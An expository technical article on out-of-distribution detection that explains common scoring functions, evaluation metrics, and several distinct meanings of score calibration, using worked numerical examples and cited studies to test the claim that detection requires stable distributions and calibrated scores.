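# Stable distributions, fixed models and calibrated scores in out-of-distribution detection

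## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what it takes for granted

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that the model was never meant to handle. For example, a classifier trained to name dishes from photographs will pick an answer from its fixed list for any image a user uploads, even a selfie. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this example in their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they say a well-trained food classifier should detect that the selfie is not food and reject it. In a self-driving car, a detector would signal when to warn the driver and hand over control. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) considers detection for aircraft that use cameras to help them land, on the grounds that neural networks do well on data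 like their training data and worse on other data.

The photographs of dishes are the classifier's in-distribution (ID) data, meaning inputs from the distribution it is meant to handle. Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name of the task to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Researchers still use the 2016 paper's simple method for comparison.

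Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when a pizza is photographed by candlelight. Semantic shift introduces classes the model never learned, such as faces or a dish missing from its list. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, P(X), while semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, P(Y), and P(X) along with it.

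Most researchers in OOD detection aim to detect semantic shift and expect the model to cope with changes such as dim lighting. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer. But a classifier of medical images may have good reason to refuse any scan that differs from its training scans, including blurry ones. The line between ID and OOD is therefore partly a decision about what the system is for, and a designer can later redraw it.

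### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has two parts, a scoring function $s$ and a threshold $\tau$. The scoring function maps each input $x$ to a number, usually using the trained network, and the detector raises an alarm if $s(x) > \tau$. A higher score here means "more OOD". Many papers use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequality.

Developers usually set the threshold from ID examples alone, which helps because nobody can list in advance everything users might upload. They score a set of ID examples, sort the scores and pick a value that only a small share exceeds. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), the threshold for $n$ examples and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ is the score in position $n(1-\alpha)$, counting up from the smallest. For 1,000 examples and a tolerance of 5%, that is the 950th score. *Beyond Binary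 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the task as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a single input came from the ID distribution, and an alarm rejects that hypothesis.

The scores themselves differ in which part of the network they read. A classifier with $K$ classes first computes one real number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

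$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The method of Hendrycks and Gimpel takes the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability. With the sign reversed so that higher means more OOD, the score is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \, p_k(x).$$

The score is low if the food classifier assigns 99% probability to pizza for a picture, and high if it spreads the probability across curry, stew and soup.

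Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with a quantity they call energy:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which can be 1. The energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit, so it reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, a three-class network might give one input the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another the logits 5, −3 and −4. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the softmax probabilities are the same too, with a maximum of 0.9995 for both inputs. The energies differ, at about −10 and −5.

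Liu and colleagues show the effect on two real images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. A CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number got maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The drawback is that an energy threshold depends on the absolute size of the logits, which doesn't matter in ordinary classification.

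Two further scores look one step earlier in the network, at the feature vector $h(x)$ from which it computes the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

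$$s_{\text{Mahal}}(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary little. (The original has a minus sign in front and a maximum instead of the minimum.) The formula treats each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for all classes.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that picture on real features and found that the classes failed a test of normality at the 5% level. Their own score does without it. They scale each feature vector to length one, $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert_2$, store the scaled vectors of the training set, and measure the distance from a new input to the $k$-th closest of them, $z_{(k)}$:

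$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for its hundred-class sibling, CIFAR-100. Again the published version carries a minus sign.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the scores of ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of OOD inputs follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the threshold is 1.645, which 5% of ID scores exceed. Real scores are rarely this simple, but the example can be worked out by hand.

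The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, here 5%. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. An OOD score is below the threshold only if it is more than 1.355 standard deviations below its mean, so the detection rate is 91%. The false-alarm rate depends only on the ID scores and the threshold, so it is the same whatever the OOD inputs are. Because the detection rate depends on the OOD scores as well as the threshold, it can't be known in advance for a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

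Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other, so researchers usually also report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a more useful interpretation of the AUROC as a probability, which in the terms used here is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the difference between the two scores is normal with mean 3 and variance 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is doubled or increased by 100, but the threshold has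 to be changed in the same way to keep the same detection and false-alarm rates.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the example, this is the remaining 9%.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on which class is positive. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted as ID. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a method called ODIN, does the same, and reported that the share of OOD images missed fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) treats OOD as the positive class, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector flagged, which takes up a human reviewer's time.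 Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD as the positive class. Read literally, their "FPR@95" is therefore the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

Both versions give 9% in the example because the two distributions have the same spread. If the OOD scores had a standard deviation of 2, accepting 95% of ID inputs would let through 25% of OOD inputs, while catching 95% of OOD inputs would mean flagging 61% of ID inputs.

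AUROC and FPR95 can also favor different detectors, because FPR95 is calculated at a single threshold and AUROC across all of them. Using a network trained on CIFAR-10 and six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues found that the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% compared with the softmax score, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six datasets, a collection of textures, the energy score had a better FPR95 than the softmax score (53% against 59%) but a worse AUROC (85% against 88.5%).

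Both numbers also depend on the OOD data used in the test, so a claim that a detector works has to name that data. When Sun and colleagues tested detectors on a CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score missed 9% of house-number images and 84% of the scenes in a dataset called Places365. Nearest-neighbour distance, on the same network, missed 28% of the house-number images and 48% of the scenes.

How well a detector works in use also depends on the contamination rate, the share of its inputs that are OOD. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are OOD, the detector in the example catches 91 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary uploads. Only about one alarm in six is real, although the AUROC is 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike the AUROC, depends on how common each kind of input is.

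### The claim and where it comes from

All the figures in the example take it for granted that the two score distributions stay put. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, look at a setting in which they do not. They study continual learning, the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, so that its parameters, and often its set of classes, keep changing. Their introduction makes the claim outright: "Robust OOD detection requires stable data distributions and calibrated output scores." Continual learning, they add, violates these assumptions because it keeps updating the parameters. Their review of earlier work opens with a companion sentence, that detection methods "broadly assume a fixed model and a static data distribution". Between them the two sentences contain three premises:

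1. *The scoring function stays fixed.* An input gets the same score in deployment as it would have got on the day the developer set the threshold. For the softmax and energy scores, this means that the network's parameters must not change in any way that alters the logits. For the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, the stored class means, covariance matrix or training vectors have to go on matching the network as well.
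2. *The ID distribution stays fixed.* Legitimate inputs keep arriving in the same mix, and looking the same, as the examples that set the threshold.
3. *The scores are calibrated.* This is the slippery one. "Calibrated" can mean that a model which reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, or that a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms does give 5%, and it has other uses besides. The premise could be true on one reading and false on another.

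Continual learning can undermine several of these premises at once. If the food classifier learns to recognise ramen, its parameters change, and so does the set of inputs it ought to accept. A detector that was right to flag ramen before the update would be wrong to flag it afterwards. ElAraby and colleagues describe the boundary of what counts as OOD as a moving target. Their experiments measure how detection gets worse under such training, but the decline alone doesn't show which failed premise caused it.

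The word "robust" also has more than one meaning. ElAraby and colleagues are concerned with trouble that arises during ordinary training, and Zhang and colleagues call a system robust if it copes with natural changes such as blur. Elsewhere the word means resistance to an attacker. Lee and colleagues tested their score on adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. With both detectors accepting 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, theirs caught 95.8% of the adversarial images made by one attack method, while the best earlier detector caught 82.9%. Reliability of one kind is poor evidence for the other, because an attacker can search for inputs that score low. The claim about stable distributions and calibrated scores is best read as a claim about natural change.

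ElAraby and colleagues support both sentences by citing a paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel and a survey by Yang and colleagues. Neither work states the three premises as requirements, and Hendrycks and Gimpel come close to saying the reverse about calibration.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a separate network for each of several tasks in vision, language and speech, and tested each one on sets of ID and OOD examples. They kept the models and data fixed and did not discuss what would happen if either changed. They write that the softmax probability has "a poor direct correspondence to confidence". A network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Yet the same probabilities separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD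 data, the AUROC was 95%. They conclude that the probability can be misleading on its own but still work well for telling ID from OOD examples.

Some results were weak. For example, a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text achieved an AUROC of only 61% at detecting words from weblogs, whose style is close to a newspaper's. Still, the paper is poor support for the view that detection requires calibrated scores, if "calibrated" refers to confidence. The word can also mean that the threshold produces the intended false-alarm rate, which the paper doesn't test. It uses AUROC partly to avoid choosing a threshold, so it cannot show whether a threshold would keep that rate after deployment.

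The survey discusses a static distribution, but in a different role. Yang and colleagues write that most machine-learning models rest on a "closed-world assumption", under which test data come from the same distribution as training data. They present OOD detection as a way to handle cases where that assumption fails. In their framework, training fixes the definition of ID once, both for OOD detection and for closely related tasks. They also report, as an open problem, that most earlier detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. This appears to be a criticism of detectors that cannot tolerate changes in how ID inputs look, and it gives some indirect support to the premise of a fixed ID distribution.

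The survey distinguishes ODIN's use of temperature from standard confidence calibration, which the citation does not do. Both methods divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax, but ODIN's temperature is much larger. Yang and colleagues explain that calibration is meant to represent how likely the model is to be right on ID data. ODIN is meant to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores, and its scores may no longer be meaningful as confidences.

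The weaker claim, that detection methods *assume* a fixed model and static data, is much easier to support. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) independently describes a large body of work that studies detection under a fixed deployment distribution and does not address how detectors should evolve. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) observe that the mechanisms that protect a model's old knowledge can alter the internal representations that detectors use. The assumption also appears in remarks about implementation. Sun and colleagues mention, as a practical convenience, that one needs to extract the stored ID vectors only once, after training, which is true if the network no longer changes.

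## Four things a calibrated score can mean

ElAraby and colleagues don't define the calibration they call for. For the food classifier and its detector, it could mean any of four things:

1. *Confidence calibration.* When the classifier is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time.
2. *Threshold calibration.* The developer wanted the detector to flag 5% of ordinary food photographs, and it does flag 5%.
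3. *A calibrated probability of being OOD.* Of the uploads that get a 30% probability of not being food, 30% are not food.
4. *Comparability.* A given score means the same thing for a photograph of pizza as for one of curry, and the same thing after an update as before it.

Each takes different data to establish, and a system can have one and lack another.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the first condition as

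$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the correct class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence, usually the maximum softmax probability. The probability is an average over ID inputs and their correct labels. Checking it takes labelled examples, because somebody has to know which predictions were right.

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

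$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number. Suppose the food classifier labels 1,000 photographs, none of them with a confidence below 0.4:

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
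| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

That is within the 4% to 10% range that Guo and colleagues found typical, although a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5%. Their explanation is that after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it continues to reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

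Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. For the logits 5, −3 and −4, the top probability is 0.9995 at $T = 1$, 0.97 at $T = 2$ and 0.81 at $T = 4$. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels most likely on examples the network did not train on. For the CIFAR-100 network, this reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

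Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also show that the fit can fail if the classifier gets every labelled example right, because the likelihood then keeps rising as $T$ falls towards zero and the "calibrated" classifier ends up completely certain of everything. This can easily happen with a small set of examples.

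Guo and colleagues assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used for fitting. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a classifier is normally calibrated on one particular distribution and is unlikely to stay calibrated on another. OOD inputs are an extreme case of such a change. According to *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), nothing controls the uncertainty of ordinary networks on such inputs unless training includes OOD data.

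A selfie has no correct label among the dishes, so the right confidence for any answer is zero. A softmax classifier can't output that, because its $k$ probabilities add up to one and the largest must therefore be at least $1/k$. This minimum is 10% for ten classes and 50% for two. Raising the temperature lowers the confidence towards the minimum but never below it.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed an early remedy, which stretches the available range so that it starts at zero:

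$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With ten classes, rescaling changes a confidence of 0.1 to 0 and 0.55 to 0.5, and leaves 1 unchanged. The test set had equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and every prediction on an OOD image counted as wrong. The error measure resembles the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. Adding rescaling to temperature scaling lowered this error from 19.4% to 17.8% for a CIFAR-10 network, but only from 14.7% to 14.4% for CIFAR-100.

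The gains were small because rescaling barely changes confident predictions. It lowers a confidence $p$ by $(1-p)/(k-1)$, which is at most $1/k$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 1. An OOD image that a ten-class network labels with 95% confidence still gets 94% after rescaling. Most of the improvement in the paper came from its main method, outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier. Adding it reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 6.7%.

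Perfectly calibrated confidence can still be useless as an OOD score. The food classifier in the table is right on 76% of photographs. If it reported 76% confidence for every photograph, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence would not help identify which uploads are selfies. No threshold on that constant could give a 5% false-alarm rate, because it would flag either every photograph or none.

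### A false-alarm rate that matches its target

Threshold calibration is a condition on the share of ID inputs whose scores exceed the threshold. If the target is $\alpha$, the condition is

$$P(s(X) > \tau \mid X \text{ is ID}) = \alpha.$$

This is an average over ID inputs only. The developer needs a calibration set of ID examples, preferably ones the network did not train on, but they don't need class labels. (Researchers who fit temperatures also use the term "calibration set", but they mean labelled examples.) *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that ID examples are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but that choosing the best trade-off between false alarms and misses would also require OOD examples.

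A bad detector can meet this condition. One that ignores the photograph and flags one upload in twenty at random has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but its detection rate is also 5%. A classifier with poorly calibrated confidence, such as the overconfident one in the table, can also meet the condition, because the threshold depends on how ID scores rank against one another.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a general method that works with any score. It converts the score of a new input into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of $n$ calibration examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$. With higher scores meaning more OOD, the reverse of their convention, the p-value is

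$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 999 photographs and 30 of them score at least as high as a new upload. The p-value is 31/1,000, or 3.1%, so a detector with a 5% target raises an alarm. An ID upload has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 5% or less if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration set.

However, that chance is also averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and the developer has only one. If that set happens to contain too few high-scoring photographs, the threshold will be too low for as long as it stays in use. Bates and colleagues warn that this can affect a large fraction of practitioners.

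*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes the uncertainty with a beta distribution, so its size is easy to calculate. With 99 calibration examples and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate averages 5% over possible calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Both papers offer stricter rules that keep the rate at or below the target with a probability the developer chooses, such as 90%. These rules can lower the detection rate.

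### A probability of being out-of-distribution

Somebody who has to review the alarms will want to know how likely each one is to be real. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of being OOD that a system reports for input $x$. It is calibrated if

$$P(X \text{ is OOD} \mid q(X) = r) = r \quad \text{for every reported value } r.$$

Here the average runs over everything that arrives, ID and OOD together, so it depends on the contamination rate. Take the detector from the earlier example, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 91%. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs are OOD, the share of alarms that are real is

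$$\frac{0.91\,\varepsilon}{0.91\,\varepsilon + 0.05\,(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

When 1% of inputs are OOD, this gives about 16% real alarms, the one in six found earlier. When 10% are OOD, it gives about 67%, even though the detector, its threshold and both of its error rates are the same. A developer who measured the first figure and told reviewers to expect it would be badly wrong in the second case, although the threshold would still be perfectly calibrated.

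Bates and colleagues address the same problem through the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Their example is a bank that flags unusual transactions, where each false alarm can mean a manual review and a call to a customer. Test sets can make the false discovery rate look too low. Hendrycks and colleagues use one OOD example for every five ID examples in their detection experiments. At that ratio, 78% of the example detector's alarms would be real.

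A probability for an individual input needs more than the contamination rate. *OODD* (2025), which introduces a detector that compares inputs with a changing dictionary of likely outliers, uses Bayes' rule. In terms of the probability of being OOD, the rule is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\varepsilon\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

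where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the probability densities of ID and OOD inputs. A developer can estimate $p_{\text{in}}$ from ID data. The trouble is $p_{\text{out}}$, which describes inputs that may not have turned up yet.

The choice of $p_{\text{out}}$ can greatly change the probability that an input is OOD. Suppose again that ID scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that 1% of inputs are OOD, and that an upload scores 3. If OOD scores are normal with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the upload has a 48% probability of being OOD. If their mean is 5, the probability is 11%, because a score as low as 3 would be unusual for such outliers. The ID data and the 5% threshold are identical in both cases, so the developer could not use ID data alone to decide which probability to report, however much they collected.

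One way around this is to learn the probability that an input is ID from labelled ID and OOD examples. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) does this by training a small add-on network on three features: the distance to the nearest class mean, the largest similarity to any class mean, and how evenly the softmax spreads its probability. The paper argues that with enough examples and a flexible enough network, the output converges to the true probability.

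Here "true" means true for the mix of examples in training. If half of them are OOD, the probabilities are right for a stream in which half the inputs are OOD. If the contamination rate changes but the outliers are of the same kind, multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old corrects the probabilities. For example, a 90% probability from a half-and-half training set means odds of 9 to 1. In a stream with 1% contamination, the odds become 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. This correction isn't enough if the outliers are of a new kind.

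In a related medical example from Moreo, a pandemic changes how common a virus is, and doctors need to estimate its new prevalence to recalibrate a classifier that reads lung X-rays. Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier on a new distribution is equivalent to estimating how common each class is there, in the sense that a perfect solution to one problem yields a solution to the other. In OOD detection, for example, calibrated OOD probabilities give a stream's contamination rate, because their average over the stream equals that rate. But a correct average doesn't show that the probabilities are useful. If the rate is 1%, a system that assigns 1% to every upload is calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer tell which uploads are OOD.

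One minus the softmax confidence is a poor substitute for a calibrated OOD probability, because the softmax divides all its probability among the known classes as though one of them must be right. A photograph that could be either curry or stew may get a confidence of 50%, and so an OOD score of 50%, even though it is certainly food. With $k$ classes, the score also can't exceed $1 - 1/k$, so a two-class classifier could never give an input more than a 50% probability of being OOD.

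### Scores that mean the same thing everywhere

Suppose half of all food photographs show pizza and half show curry, and the detector flags 1% of the pizzas and 9% of the curries. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as intended. But anyone who mostly photographs curry will get false alarms more often than that, and if curry grows to 80% of uploads, the overall rate rises to 7.4%.

Comparability rules this out. In its strictest form, for false alarms, it requires ID scores to have the same distribution in every group $g$, whether the groups are classes, tasks or versions of the model:

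$$P(s(X) > t \mid X \text{ is ID},\, G = g) \text{ is the same for every } g, \text{ at every } t.$$

Each probability is an average within one group, so checking the condition requires ID examples from every group. Comparability doesn't imply threshold calibration. If a poorly chosen threshold flags 12% of pizzas and 12% of curries, the scores may be comparable even though the false-alarm rate is wrong. Confidence calibration doesn't guarantee comparability. Among predictions made with 90% confidence, a classifier might be right 99% of the time when it answers "pizza" and 81% of the time when it answers "curry". If it gives both answers equally often, its average accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence.

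Real networks show gaps of this kind. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set a single threshold for a 5% overall false-alarm rate and then measured the rate in each class. With the largest logit as the score, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and from 0% to 27% across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The worst case was a traffic-sign network, where a detector that learned a boundary around the ID data rejected 99% of one class.

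They set a separate threshold for each class the network predicts. This brought all the CIFAR-10 classes to about 5% and narrowed the range for ImageNet to between 5% and 10%. The average share of outliers missed rose from 57% to 65% with the ImageNet network but fell from 73% to 71% with one trained on CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that the method works poorly for rare classes. If a class has fewer than 19 calibration examples, the p-value formula cannot give a value of 5% or lower, so a detector with a 5% target would never raise an alarm for that class.

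In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) also chose class-specific thresholds for a system that looks for signs of drug damage in mouse livers. They found that Mahalanobis scores differed strongly between healthy tissue and the known types of disease. Using a single threshold would have treated all of these as one population.

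Groups can also be based on properties other than class, such as the size of the box that an object-detection system draws around each object in an image. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) give an example in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* in which small and large boxes are equally common. ID scores average 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, and OOD scores average 2 higher in each group. All scores have a standard deviation of 1 around these averages. A single threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes flags about 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones. It catches 76% of small OOD boxes and no large ones. Separate thresholds for each size flag 5% of ID boxes and catch 64% of OOD boxes in both groups.

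The AUROC in the example rises from 71% to 92% when the detector compares each box only with others of its own size. AUROC is based on pairs of ID and OOD boxes. Half of these pairs mix sizes, and their scores only show which box is small. Scores that are not comparable can therefore harm the ranking as well as the false-alarm rate.

On two sets of real images, a single 5% threshold gave false-alarm rates from 0.05% to 20.1% in one set and from 0% to 36.6% in the other, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Grouping by size alone still left one group in the second set at 36.2%. The highest rate fell to 5.3% only when Lee, Park and Kang also separated boxes at the edge. Scores that are comparable across one set of groups may be far from comparable across another, so anyone claiming comparability has to name the groups. If the detector is to use the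 groups, it must also be able to recognise them in deployment, as it can with box sizes or predicted classes.

The claim also has to specify what is equal, because two labels can have the same false-alarm rate even though an alarm on one is more likely to be OOD than an alarm on the other. Suppose the food detector has a 5% false-alarm rate for both pizza and curry, and catches 91% of OOD uploads whichever label the classifier gives them. Of 10,000 uploads, 4,950 are pizzas, 4,950 are curries, and 100 are selfies, of which the classifier calls 90 "curry" and 10 "pizza". If it labels all the food correctly, about 25% of the alarms on "curry" are for OOD uploads, compared with about 4% of the alarms on "pizza".

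When the groups are versions of a model, the developer has to score ID examples with each version. Suppose an update doubles every logit. The predicted classes stay the same, but the energy of an upload with logits 5, −3 and −4 falls from about −5 to about −10. With a threshold of −8, the detector flags the upload before the update and accepts it afterwards.

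## Whether a detector needs calibrated class probabilities

The third premise, read as a demand for confidence calibration, requires a classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy. A detector doesn't need this, because it only has to tell ID inputs from OOD ones. The softmax score is the classifier's confidence with the sign reversed, so a detector that uses it needs the two groups to differ in confidence. They can differ even when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

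### Ranking without calibration

Suppose the food classifier gives every food photograph a confidence between 97% and 100%, and every selfie a confidence between 90% and 96%. It identifies the right dish in 76% of the food photographs, so its confidence in them is too high. Its confidence in the selfies is even further off, because every answer is wrong. But every selfie still gets a lower confidence than every food photograph, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, and a threshold of 96.5% separates the two groups without error.

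Doubling every score leaves the AUROC alone, and so does any other strictly increasing change. Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function, and replace every score $s(x)$ with $g(s(x))$. An OOD input outscores an ID input after the change exactly when it did before, so

$$P\bigl(g(s(X_{\text{out}})) > g(s(X_{\text{in}}))\bigr) = P\bigl(s(X_{\text{out}}) > s(X_{\text{in}})\bigr).$$

Tied scores also stay tied. If the threshold moves from $\tau$ to $g(\tau)$, the same inputs raise alarms. The developer doesn't need to know $g$, because the 950th of the 1,000 transformed calibration scores is the transformed threshold.

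The rescaling that Hendrycks and colleagues used is a change of this kind, so it lowered their calibration error but cannot have changed the AUROC. Likewise, raising every confidence to the tenth power would turn 90% into 35% and ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated classifier, but would not affect detection.

Calibration does matter to a developer who treats the confidence as the actual probability of being correct. Such a developer might reject every prediction below 70% confidence because 70% sounds safe, without looking at any scores. Calibrating the classifier would then change how many food photographs fall below that threshold. This problem doesn't arise when the developer sets the threshold from a calibration set.

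### What temperature does to the ranking

Because temperature scaling never changes which class comes first, it is easy to conclude that it can't change the OOD ranking either. But the predicted class depends on the order of the logits within one image, whereas the OOD ranking compares different images. Written in terms of the gaps between the largest logit $f_{\hat y}$ and the others, the top probability is

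$$\max_k p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat y} e^{-(f_{\hat y}(x) - f_j(x))/T}}.$$

With two classes, the top softmax probability depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with that gap at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore keeps the scores in the same order and cannot affect the AUROC. Results in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) agree with this. One of the paper's tasks was to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, a two-class task. On three sets of artificial outliers, the plain softmax score had AUROCs of 47.9%, 30.6% and 13.2%, and so did the temperature-scaled score.

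With three or more classes, the order can change. Take one input with logits 2, 0 and 0, and another with logits 3, 2 and −10:

| Logits | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.655 | 0.379 | 0.3338 |
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.731 | 0.661 | 0.459 | 0.3349 |

At a temperature of 1, the second input has the lower top probability and so looks more OOD, but at 10 the first one does. The order flips at a temperature of about 1.44, so even a mild correction for overconfidence could reverse it. At low temperatures, the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the highest logit and the next highest, which is only 1 for the second input. The average gap matters more as the temperature rises, and it is 7 for the second input but only 2 for the first.

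Whether the flip helps depends on which of the two inputs is OOD. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* offers an explanation of why high temperatures helped its method, ODIN. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. For large $T$ and $K$ classes,

$$\max_k p_k(x) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}.$$

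A large $U_1$ raises the confidence and a large $U_2$ lowers it. In the networks the paper examined, ID images tended to have a larger $U_1$, which helps a detector separate them from outliers. But among images with a similar $U_1$, the ID images also tended to have a larger $U_2$, which lowered their confidence towards that of the outliers. Raising the temperature shrinks the $U_2$ term and leaves the $U_1$ term.

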